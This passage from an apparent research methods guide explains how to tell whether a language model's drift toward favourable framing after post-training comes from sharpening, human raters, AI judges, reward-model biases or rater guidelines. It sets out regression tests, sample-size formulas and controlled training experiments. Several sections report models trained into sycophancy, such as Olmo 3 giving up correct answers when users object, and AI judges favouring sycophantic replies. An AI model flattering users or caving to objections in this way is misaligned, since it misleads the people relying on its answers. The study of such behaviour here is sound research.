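When answers become less varied depends on the training data. In Olmo 3, the Think models lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during SFT and another 4% during DPO, while the Instruct models lost 38% and then 23%. A framing shift during Instruct's DPO stage might therefore come from sharpening, even though it appears at the stage the rater explanation predicts.

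Research on confidence shows a related change in calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions where it reports 80% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models regardless of chat template.

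In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) recovered much of the calibration lost in post-training by blending a model's weights from before and after it. Some blends were more accurate than either original model. If such a blend keeps the post-trained model's accuracy but loses its framing shift, greater accuracy is unlikely to have caused the shift. The result would not show whether sharpening or rater preferences caused it, because blending can weaken the effects of both.

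Not every model becomes sharper. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied on some data sets. In the sampling study, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B matched a 70/30 target better than the base version did. An investigator therefore has to measure sharpening on the specific checkpoints and items being studied.

### The slope-and-intercept test

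To do this, the investigator plots each item's log-odds of the favourable frame at the later checkpoint against its log-odds at the earlier one, then fits a line:

later log-odds = intercept + slope × earlier log-odds

A slope above 1 shows sharpening. A positive intercept shows a general favourable tilt, because an item that started at 50% now leans towards the favourable frame. The table shows three invented cases.

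| Earlier rate | Sharpening alone (slope 4, intercept 0) | Tilt alone (slope 1, intercept 1.22) | Some of both (slope 2, intercept 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 69% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 60% |
| 60% | 84% | 84% | 77% |

The raters in the first section's worked example would produce the tilt in the third column at β = 3. For items that start at 60%, the tilt gives the same result as sharpening by a factor of 4. The two differ for items that start at other rates, most clearly below 50%, where sharpening lowers the rate and a tilt raises it. The test should therefore include facts that the earlier checkpoint usually put unfavourably. In the last column, the item at 40% stays there because sharpening and the tilt cancel out.

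Items that cross 50% are especially informative. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number never changes which option comes first. Sharpening therefore can't turn a preference for one fixed wording into a preference for the other.

One-sided training can reverse a model's leaning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of six cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to favour the trained side even when the base model had leaned the other way, and this preference carried over to topics absent from training. The study tested value judgements rather than frames, but it shows how models can shift when the training signal favours one side.

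The slope can also fall below 1. If SFT examples use the favourable frame 70% of the time for every kind of fact, and the model imitates them perfectly, every item will move to 70%, giving a slope of 0 and an intercept of 0.85. The model will then frame items that started at 50% more favourably and items that started at 90% less favourably.

A positive intercept indicates a favourable tilt that sharpening doesn't explain, but it doesn't show that the raters caused it. Supervised examples, a reward for length or a warmer tone could also produce a positive intercept.

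A straight line is also not always the right description. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), which uses the same kind of line to correct classifiers' probabilities, notes that the fit depends on assumptions that real data may not meet. If surgery items shift and business items don't, a single line fitted to both will not describe either group well. The investigator should look at the plot and fit topics separately where they differ.

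### Noise and extreme rates

Random error in the earlier measurement makes the slope too small. Suppose most items have true starting rates between 30% and 70%, a standard deviation of about 0.45 in log-odds. If the investigator estimates each rate from 20 answers, sampling adds an error of about the same size. Half of the measured variance is then noise, and a true slope of 4 will be estimated as about 2.

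This error can also create a false tilt. If the items' average log-odds were 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint, sharpening them fourfold raises the average to 0.8. The fitted line passes through both averages, so if its slope is 2, its intercept is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. An investigator would conclude that training had pushed neutral items from 50% to 60%, when it had only sharpened existing leanings.

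With 1,000 answers per item, the measured slope would be about 3.9 and the false tilt would almost disappear. When so many answers are too expensive, the investigator can divide the earlier answers at random into two halves and calculate:

slope = Cov(first half, later) / Cov(first half, second half)

Here each term is the items' log-odds in that set of answers. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they don't affect either covariance. If the weights are available, calculating the exact probability of each wording, as described earlier, avoids the problem.

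The slope equals the ratio of the later spread of log-odds to the earlier one, multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of log-odds, so the spreads alone don't determine the slope. If the ratio were 3.9 and the correlation 0.5, the slope would be about 2.

Rates near 0% or 100% cause a different problem. Fourfold sharpening takes an item from 90% to 99.98%, so the unfavourable frame will probably not appear in 1,000 answers, which would make the measured log-odds infinite. De Marez and colleagues had a similar problem with the rates at which models gave up true answers, so they limited those rates to between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking log-odds. The same limit would reduce this item's log-odds after sharpening from 8.8 to 6.9, making the increase look like a factor of 3.1 instead of 4.

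A logistic regression on the later checkpoint's counts avoids this limit. The investigator can also leave out items that were already extreme at the earlier checkpoint, but should identify them from a separate set of answers. Otherwise, some items will enter or leave the test by chance, and their return to their usual rates will look like an effect of training.

### When sharpening comes from raters or changes the lean

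Raters can cause sharpening without preferring favourable frames in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar, predictable text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, measuring how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. More typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings.

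If t is the strength of this taste for typical text and β is the strength of optimisation as before, their theory gives the following for two fixed wordings:

slope = 1 + tβ

intercept = β × (other reward for the favourable wording − other reward for the unfavourable wording)

"Other reward" means everything in the reward except the preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated t at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. They used the average probability per token, whereas the theory uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates support a slope above 1 but don't predict its size.

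Raters who prefer familiar wording would choose "90% survive" if operations were usually described that way. They would also choose "5% unemployed" over "95% employed", because reports normally give the unemployment rate. A test should include facts whose usual wording is unfavourable. If raters prefer the usual wording whether it is favourable or unfavourable, they are rewarding familiarity rather than the favourable frame.

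Sharpening can also change which frame is more common if a frame can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model uses the favourable frame 40% of the time, always in the same words, and divides the other 60% equally among three unfavourable sentences. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.16 for the favourable sentence and 0.04 for each unfavourable one, or 0.12 for the three together. After rescaling, the favourable frame's share is 57%, so it becomes the more common frame even though the sentences' ranking hasn't changed. The slope-and-intercept test is therefore most reliable when it compares two fixed sentences.

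For free answers, the investigator can sharpen the earlier checkpoint directly with Karan and Du's method, which requires no training. It repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns higher probability. On maths problems, it made base models nearly as accurate as reinforcement learning did, so sharpening can improve accuracy as well as consistency. If the sharpened earlier checkpoint uses the favourable frame as often as the later one on the same items, sharpening alone is enough to explain the shift.

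## Separating human raters from reward models, AI judges and written guidelines

After tracing a framing shift to preference training, an investigator still has to find out who or what judged the answers and whether the reward matches people's choices. Written guidelines, AI judges and reward models can all introduce a bias that the raters don't share (see the first section).

### Who or what labelled the preference pairs

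Shifts are easiest to trace to DPO in Ai2's open models, but most or all of those models' preference labels came from machines. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes it for the smallest OLMo 2 model.

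| Model | Preference pairs | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 125,000 | Model size: Qwen3-32B's answer always beat Qwen3-0.6B's |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 125,000 | GPT-4.1, using answers from 23 open models |
| Tülu 3 8B | All | A GPT model |
| OLMo 2 1B | All | An AI judge that ranked answers from several models |

Olmo 3 Instruct also had 10,000 pairs from synthetic conversations of several turns.

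The rule based on model size comes from delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. Ai2 explains in *Olmo 3* that earlier work treated preference tuning mainly as a way to align models with human values. For its Think models, Ai2 instead chose pairs with a clear gap in capability to improve reasoning.

A framing shift at the DPO stage of these models is therefore not direct evidence about human raters. Human raters could still have influenced it indirectly, because GPT-4.1 may have learned the preferences of OpenAI's raters. A teacher model can similarly pass on older preferences through its example answers.

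Outsiders know less about commercial models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Human data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so many teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can study human preferences in public data sets, but can rarely trace a particular model's framing back to them.

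### How labels based on model size can pass on a habit

Blank and colleagues show that preference training can greatly change a model's behaviour without humans choosing the preferred answers. They measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. It reached 35% when they trained only on the pairs labelled by model size, where the larger model's answer counted as better, and fell to 0.6% when they reversed those labels.

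This is probably because Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including unintended habits. The researchers trained models on answers from 15 pairs of teachers, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

The same could happen with frames, although nobody has tested it. Suppose Qwen3-32B uses the favourable frame 60% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B uses it 40% of the time. The larger model alone uses it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, and the smaller model alone in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. When the two answers differ in frame, the favourable one is labelled as preferred in 36 of every 52 pairs, or 69%. Someone who mistook these labels for human choices would infer a stronger preference than the 60% in the first section's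 worked example.

Searching the pairs for frames might not reveal the problem. An AI judge found that the preferred answers in Olmo 3's data were no more likely than the rejected ones to agree with a view in the prompt (5.9% against 6.4%). Blank and colleagues also used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but it remained. The earlier point that only comparisons between the two frames can create a reward gap applies to a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores. A real network generalises from one kind of question to another, so other comparisons may also create a gap.

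An investigator should therefore ask the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers the same framing questions. If both models use the favourable frame equally often, a difference between them is unlikely to have caused the shift.

### Reward models that differ despite identical data

A reward model usually begins as a language model and can keep some of its original leanings after preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. As in the earlier study of one-word answers, they scored every token in each model's vocabulary, this time using 54 prompts. Half the prompts were about good things, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half were about bad things.

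They then compared words about individual achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "love". For the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked relationship words higher. The differences were about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). They found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models, including versions with no post-training.

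Reward models on a public leaderboard differ in many ways, so the more important evidence comes from reward models the researchers trained themselves. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

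They repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another data set. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That figure may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although the team's training method deliberately preserved some of the original language models' abilities.

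These results concern values expressed in single words, so applying them to framing is an inference. But if one pretrained model associates "survive" with good answers more strongly than another does, reward models built from the two could reward different frames even when trained on identical human judgements. An investigator can check this by training reward models on the same data from two different starting models. If only one scores the "90% survive" framing higher, the raters' choices alone do not explain the higher score.

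### Where reward models and AI judges differ from people

In the experiment described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual rewrites to test length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

This figure is hard to interpret when people have no clear preference. If raters are evenly split on every pair, even an unbiased reward model will disagree with the majority half the time. The paper's data on rater agreement suggest that this matters, since they imply that three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Raters choosing between the two answers at random would have been unanimous 25% of the time.

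Ties complicate the comparison slightly. The majority vote was also a noisy standard on these two attributes, so comparing how often people and models chose each version is more informative. Reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. For list formatting, reward models and people had similar preferences.

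Reward models and AI judges can also differ from human raters in opposite directions. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, the reward models somewhat less often, and the AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) about 75–85% of the time. A framing study should therefore test the reward model or judge that the developer used, with the same judging prompt.

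### Instructions to raters

Human raters' choices reflect their instructions as well as their own preferences. Lambert describes the instructions that companies agree with data suppliers as intricate documents that set out priorities and difficult cases. A rule against alarming users could lead a rater to choose "90% survive" even if they find "10% die" clearer, while an instruction to be frank about risks could have the opposite effect.

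Instructions also leave room for interpretation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research showing that raters have substantial discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and honesty. It concludes that their feedback reflects the interface as well as their preferences.

To separate instructions from taste, an investigator can randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs under three sets of instructions:

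- a bare request to choose the better answer
- the developer's full guidelines
- the full guidelines without any passage about reassurance or alarm

If the favourable frame wins 50% of comparisons under the first and third sets but 60% under the second, the passage about reassurance accounts for the lean. If the frame wins 60% under all three, the raters' own taste is a better explanation.

Some developers publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Investigators can use these to choose which passages to test, but the raters may never have seen a published rule, and an AI judge may have received a different version. Investigators need the instructions that raters and AI judges had when the developer collected the data.

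### Whether ratings express stable preferences

Raters may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings, ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The researchers attribute such differences to surface wording, although the reactor prompts were similar in meaning rather than logically equivalent. They also acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging abstract values, so these figures may overstate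 the instability of ordinary comparisons.

Random inconsistency weakens a preference without creating one. If raters guess in 40% of comparisons and choose the favourable frame 60% of the time in the rest, that frame wins 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56% overall. Systematic inconsistency is more serious because the errors do not cancel out. In PluriHarms, for example, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65).

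Working conditions could have a similar effect. Raters who have spent hours reading distressing material might begin to prefer comforting answers, and if many of them work under the same conditions, their choices would shift in the same direction. This is only a hypothesis, but a developer could test it by randomising the order of tasks and checking whether raters choose the favourable frame more often after distressing ones.

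Repeating some pairs on another day, with the order of the answers reversed, helps to show whether an average reflects a strong preference among some raters or a weak one among all of them. Suppose the favourable frame wins 60% of comparisons. If a fifth of raters always choose it and the rest choose at random, raters will make the same choice both times in 60% of repeats. If every rater chooses it 60% of the time, they will do so in only 52%.

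### Finding out what a preference data set rewards

Before recruiting raters, an investigator can search existing preference data for signs of a lean. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that doesn't require choosing the features in advance:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into numerical representations of their meaning, and subtract one from the other.
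2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and check the description against new pairs.
4. Use a regression to estimate how each feature is associated with winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

One result matches the rater explanation unusually closely. In Community Alignment, answers that were framed optimistically and left out criticism had a 12-point advantage in predicted win rate. The method compares pairs in which the first answer has this feature with pairs in which the second does, so a 12-point advantage means winning about 56% of the time.

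But leaving out criticism changes the content, so the result is about emphasis rather than a choice between logically equivalent wordings. The regression also didn't control for tone. Other data sets may show the opposite preference. Reddit users preferred answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, though raters in Community Alignment did not.

Another result from Community Alignment shows why such associations need careful interpretation. Answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point disadvantage, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably didn't choose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet, but nothing built into a standard preference model rules out that explanation.

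Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences raters express from those a data set can measure. For framing, what can be measured depends on how many pairs contain both frames. Their method uses only 32 features, so it could miss a difference as specific as survival versus death. A framing study should therefore use a language model to label the frame in each answer, then count the pairs in which the frames differ and add frame directly to the regression.

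Tools that start from a list of traits can help identify what else to control for. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that raters favoured politer answers in the PRISM and MultiPref data sets but showed almost no such preference in general arena data. The investigator also has to check who supplied the labels. A GPT model labelled the Tülu 3 mixture, one of Movva and colleagues' seven data sets.

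### Showing people and the reward model the same pairs

In the most direct test, human raters and the reward model judge the same pairs of answers that differ only in frame. The investigator can make the pairs with RATE and check them as described in the section on tone.

The raters should resemble the developer's raters and follow the same instructions. The order of the answers should be random, and a tie should count as half a win for each frame. Isolating the frame may make it more noticeable, so a second version of the test can use ordinary pairs, in which the answers differ in content, and randomly assign a frame to each answer. Random assignment prevents length, tone and quality from varying systematically with the frame.

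A preference of 55% is a sensible target, since it is close to the 56% for optimistic answers in Community Alignment. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent comparisons is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. About 190 comparisons would be enough to detect a 60% preference.

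Real tests need more, because each rater judges several pairs and several raters judge each pair. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, as do choices about the same item. The required number grows by approximately this factor:

1 + (pairs per rater − 1) × ρ₁ + (raters per pair − 1) × ρ₂

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between choices by the same rater, and ρ₂ is the correlation between choices about the same pair. If each rater judges 20 pairs, 30 raters judge each pair, and the correlations are 0.1 and 0.05, the factor is 4.35. The test then needs about 3,400 comparisons.

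Adding raters can't make up for too few pairs. With ten pairs and a ρ₂ of 0.05, even unlimited raters would provide no more information than 10 / 0.05 = 200 independent comparisons. The test would need at least 40 pairs, and preferably many more.

A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score, so the investigator needs to test many items but score each only once. If the model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the investigator can convert each score difference into an implied preference probability and compare it with the human figure. With DPO, the only reward is implied by the probabilities of the checkpoints before and after training, so calculating it would only restate the framing shift. Training a separate reward model on the same preference pairs gives a more useful comparison, though that model may have its own biases.

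### Interpreting the four outcomes

| | Reward model favours the favourable frame | Reward model favours neither frame |
|---|---|---|
| **People favour the favourable frame** | Consistent with the rater explanation | Raters' taste did not reach the reward |
| **People favour neither frame** | The lean entered through the labels, the guidelines or the reward model | The reward for framing itself does not explain the shift |

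If people prefer "90% survive" to "10% die" and the reward model also scores it higher, the investigator should compare the sizes of the two preferences. If people choose it 52% of the time but the reward model's scores imply 65%, raters may have started the model's bias, but most of it came from somewhere else. Even a close match could be a coincidence if the reward model inherited its bias from pretraining, so the investigator should also check whether the preference data show the same bias.

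If only people favour the frame, their preference may have been too rare in the training data for the reward model to learn. The shift then probably came from another source, such as supervised examples. If only the reward model favours it, that seriously weakens the rater explanation. The next step is to give the same pairs to any AI judge the developer used, and to compare reward models built on different pretrained models.

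When neither shows a preference, length, tone or sharpening may explain the shift, but the investigator must first work out how large a preference the test could have missed. With 780 independent comparisons and an even split, the 95% interval for the human preference runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. Under the idealised formula in the first section, a 53.5% preference would raise the favourable frame's share from 50% to about 60% at β = 3. Raters could therefore have caused a ten-point framing shift even if the test found an even split.

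The raters in the test must also represent the people who judged the model's training data. For Olmo 3, model size or GPT-4.1 determined the preferred response in nearly all of the training pairs. So even if people recruited today and a reward model trained on those pairs both preferred "90% survive", their agreement would not show that human raters caused Olmo 3's framing shift.

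## Running training experiments that separate the causes

Most of the tests so far examine checkpoints, reward models or raters as they are. A stronger test changes the suspected cause and checks whether the framing shift changes with it. An investigator trains copies of one SFT checkpoint on different versions of the preference data, then compares how often each copy uses the favourable frame. The copies share their pretraining, supervised examples and any habits from a teacher model. If the rest of the training setup also stays the same, the preference data is the only systematic difference between them.

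*Rewriting History* (2025) shows how closely two runs can match. The researchers resumed OLMo 2's pretraining from a saved checkpoint and altered only certain documents, for example swapping the gender of pronouns. They kept the document order, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's internal state. Even so, exact repeats of the same stretch of training gave slightly different models. The researchers attribute this variation to splitting the work across many processors, so they repeated every condition, including the unaltered one.

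*Value Drifts* reports the closest existing experiment to a framing study. It generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on contested topics, then trained models with the supporting answers labelled as preferred, and again with the labels reversed. DPO strengthened a stance that SFT had already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards the opposite stance. With PPO, which is reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, support for immigration in a small Llama model changed by 0 points under one labelling and −2 under the other. An investigator should therefore use the developer's own algorithm, and shouldn't expect reversed labels to produce an equal and opposite shift.

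### The seven arms

Each version of the training is an arm of the experiment.

| Arm | Training data | What it isolates | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | One answer from each pair, picked at random, for the copy to imitate | The effect of more training on the same texts | The objective, and often the learning rate |
| Original pairs | The developer's pairs and labels | The whole shift | Nothing |
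| Frame-balanced pairs | The same pairs, with frames assigned at random | The link between frame and winning | How well the frame fits the surrounding text |
| Length-matched pairs | Pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time | The link between length and winning | Topics, detail and quality |
| Both corrections | Length-matched pairs with frames assigned at random | What remains without either link | Everything that either correction changes |
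| Randomised labels | The same pairs, with winners picked by coin toss | The combined effect of everything in the labels | The reward for quality, which also disappears |
| Reversed labels | The original pairs, with labels reversed only where the frames differ | Whether those pairs can turn the shift around | Length, tone and quality in those pairs |

The continued SFT arm uses a random answer from each pair because imitating only the preferred answers would reintroduce the raters' choices. It also needs a learning rate comparable to that of the preference-trained arm. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that learn to follow cues in their prompts, the SFT control had ten times the learning rate of the DPO arm, so the paper notes that the two differed in more than their objective.

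Even with matched settings, continued SFT isn't always a neutral baseline. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from eleven Llama checkpoints whose answers to survey questions ranged from almost always Republican to almost always Democratic. More SFT on a roughly even mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought every checkpoint back to the middle, whereas DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they started.

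If an SFT checkpoint used the favourable frame 70% of the time, continued SFT on evenly split texts might pull it towards 50%, while DPO on frame-balanced pairs might leave it near 70%. That 20-point gap would not be evidence about the labels. The randomised-label arm helps because it keeps the developer's objective.

The result of the frame-balanced arm depends on how the investigator balances the frames. Dropping pairs until the favourable frame wins half the time removes the link between frame and winning, whatever caused it. In the section on tone, raters who liked warmth and didn't care about frames still chose the favourable answer 58% of the time. If warmth caused the shift, dropping pairs could still remove it, and the investigator would wrongly attribute it to a preference for favourable frames.

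A better method keeps every pair and its label. For each pair whose answers differ in frame, the investigator rewrites the relevant sentences, with probability one half, to swap the frames. Warmer answers still win as often as before, so a shift caused by a reward for warmth should still appear. The separation is imperfect because a model trained on the original pairs may have learned to treat the favourable frame as a sign of warmth. The investigator would then attribute part of warmth's effect to the frame.

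Length matching requires dropping pairs, so the investigator should drop the same number at random from every other arm. The investigator should also compare the remaining preferred answers with those in the original data, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers affected the trained model's performance more than the gap between preferred and rejected answers did. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length can also redirect training towards another feature, such as confidence (see the section on length).

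Randomising the labels removes the influence of frame, length, tone and quality. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses shuffled labels to apply the same optimisation pressure with almost no information in the data. A more selective shuffle can isolate one feature. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) trained models on a teacher's one-word choices and included a control that shuffled the choices between prompts while keeping the overall set of words the same. In a framing study, the investigator could shuffle the labels so that the favourable frame still wins 60% of the pairs that differ in frame, with those pairs chosen at random. Length, tone and quality would then no longer predict the winner. If a copy of the model trained on these labels still shifted, the frame's win rate would be enough to cause the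 shift.

### A worked example

Suppose the experiment gives these rates of favourable framing.

| Arm | Favourable frame |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint with no further training | 50% |
| Continued SFT | 53% |
| Both corrections | 54% |
| Frame-balanced pairs | 60% |
| Length-matched pairs | 63% |
| Original pairs | 68% |

The shift to explain is 18 percentage points, from 50% to 68%. The share attributed to each cause depends slightly on which cause the investigator removes first.

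| Source | Frame labels removed first | Length removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Frame labels | 68 − 60 = 8 | 63 − 54 = 9 |
| Length | 60 − 54 = 6 | 68 − 63 = 5 |
| Continued training | 53 − 50 = 3 | 53 − 50 = 3 |
| Unexplained | 54 − 53 = 1 | 54 − 53 = 1 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

Depending on the order, frame labels therefore account for 8 points and length for 6, or frame labels for 9 and length for 5. Neither order is more correct, so a study should report both results.

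The results from the two orders can differ much more. Suppose the frame-balanced arm had reached 66% and the length-matched arm 65%, with the other rates unchanged. Frame labels would then account for 2 points and length for 12 if frame were corrected first, but length would account for 3 and frame labels for 11 if length were corrected first. This could happen if frame and length usually went together in the data, so that a model trained without one signal relied on the other. An investigator who made only one correction at a time would conclude that neither mattered much, so the experiment needs an arm with both corrections.

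The 8 or 9 points show that the labels rewarded the favourable frame, but human raters' own preferences may not be the reason. The labels could instead reflect an AI judge, written guidelines or raters who chose whichever frame the user hoped for. The investigator should therefore give every copy the opposed-interests test and run the direct rater test from the previous section.

The unexplained point could come from tone, chance or the preference objective. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of an objective changing a model. In models trained to predict the outcomes of events, preference-style training moved probability to outcomes that should have had none. With 64 or more comparisons, it moved about 38 to 43 percentage points. In every run, this exceeded the drift in a control for continued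 training by at least 32 points. More comparisons did not reduce the error, because it was present at the objective's optimum. Continued SFT cannot reveal this kind of effect, so the most reliable comparisons are between arms that use the same objective.

The reversed-label arm is a further check. The original labels raised the log-odds of the favourable frame by 0.35 relative to the frame-balanced arm. If reversing them had an equal and opposite effect, the rate would fall from the frame-balanced arm's 60% to about 51%. It could fall further, because reversing a label also rewards the shorter, colder or worse answer if the original winner was longer, warmer or better. The one-sided results in *Value Drifts* suggest that it could also fall less.

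### Controls that change random examples

An edit to the training data can change behaviour just by disturbing training, regardless of which examples it affects. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* shows how misleading this can be. The researchers trained a Llama model to judge claims true or false. Some claims were in their original wording and others were in one of five styles, such as authoritative or sensationalist. To make the model more likely to believe claims in one style, they gave less weight during training to its mistakes on false claims in that style.

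Credulity was measured as the average probability the model gave to false claims being true. It was 0.532 when every training example had full weight. Reducing the weight of false authoritative claims raised it to 0.585, but reducing the weight of the same number of randomly chosen false claims raised it further, to 0.641, so the first increase may not be an effect of the authoritative style. The increase with random claims was 0.109 overall. Credulity rose for all six kinds of claim, though only by 0.013 for emotional ones.

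The version aimed at authoritative claims wasn't well targeted either. It raised credulity by about 0.05 for every kind of claim, and no more for authoritative claims than for most others. Without the random control, an investigator could easily have attributed a general loss of scepticism to one style. The study measured which claims a model accepts, not how it frames what it writes, so applying the result to framing is an inference.

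In the same study, relabelling the false claims as true, which resembles the reversed-label arm, made the model accept claims so indiscriminately that the researchers abandoned the method. The treatment that made Llama more credulous also made a Mistral model less credulous, which is a good reason to repeat a framing experiment with a second SFT checkpoint from another model family.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes whether an edit to training examples moves behaviour in the intended direction from whether it moves behaviour further than the same edit to matched random examples. The control for the frame-balanced arm swaps a sentence unrelated to framing, such as one about visiting hours, in an equal number of pairs. The control for the reversed-label arm reverses the labels on an equal number of pairs in which both answers use the same frame.

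Those random pairs should match the targeted ones in length difference as well as number. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a DPO-trained model ranked the preferred answer higher 63.3% of the time. Reversing 10% of the labels at random reduced this only to 62.3%, while reversing 10% according to answer length reduced it to 51.7%. If favourable answers tend to be longer, reversing their labels introduces a length pattern that a random control lacks.

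The investigator should also repeat the random controls with different random choices. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used ten random reassignments of people's preferences in each of four combinations of model and data set. The real preferences widened the model's margin between preferred and rejected answers more than any of the forty reassignments did. Even if the real preferences had carried no information, they would have had a one in eleven chance of ranking first in each combination. A single comparison needs 19 random versions to reduce that chance to 5%.

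### How many training runs each arm needs

Two training runs on identical data can give different results because of the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) built several training sets to improve a model's accuracy in Greek. When they later retrained one configuration with three seeds, accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

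They give a formula for the number of runs per arm needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. Theirs was about 4.4 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points would have required about 11 runs per arm. The table applies the formula to the worked example, assuming σ is 2 points.

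| Comparison | Difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs and frame-balanced pairs | 8 points | 2 |
| Original pairs and length-matched pairs | 5 points | 4 |
| Frame-balanced pairs and length-matched pairs | 3 points | 10 |
| Both corrections and continued SFT | 1 point | 84 |

A few runs per arm could therefore show that frame labels and length both matter, but showing that frame labels matter more would take about ten. Confirming that the unexplained point is real would take more runs than most investigators could do. The smallest run counts are too low because the formula treats σ as known. Three runs narrowed Kirouane and Petrocheilos's σ only to between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

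Nobody has measured how much framing varies between seeds. In the Greek study, the typical length of the model's reasoning was stable, at 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. It makes sense to train the original-pairs arm several times before any other and use the results to decide how many runs each arm needs.

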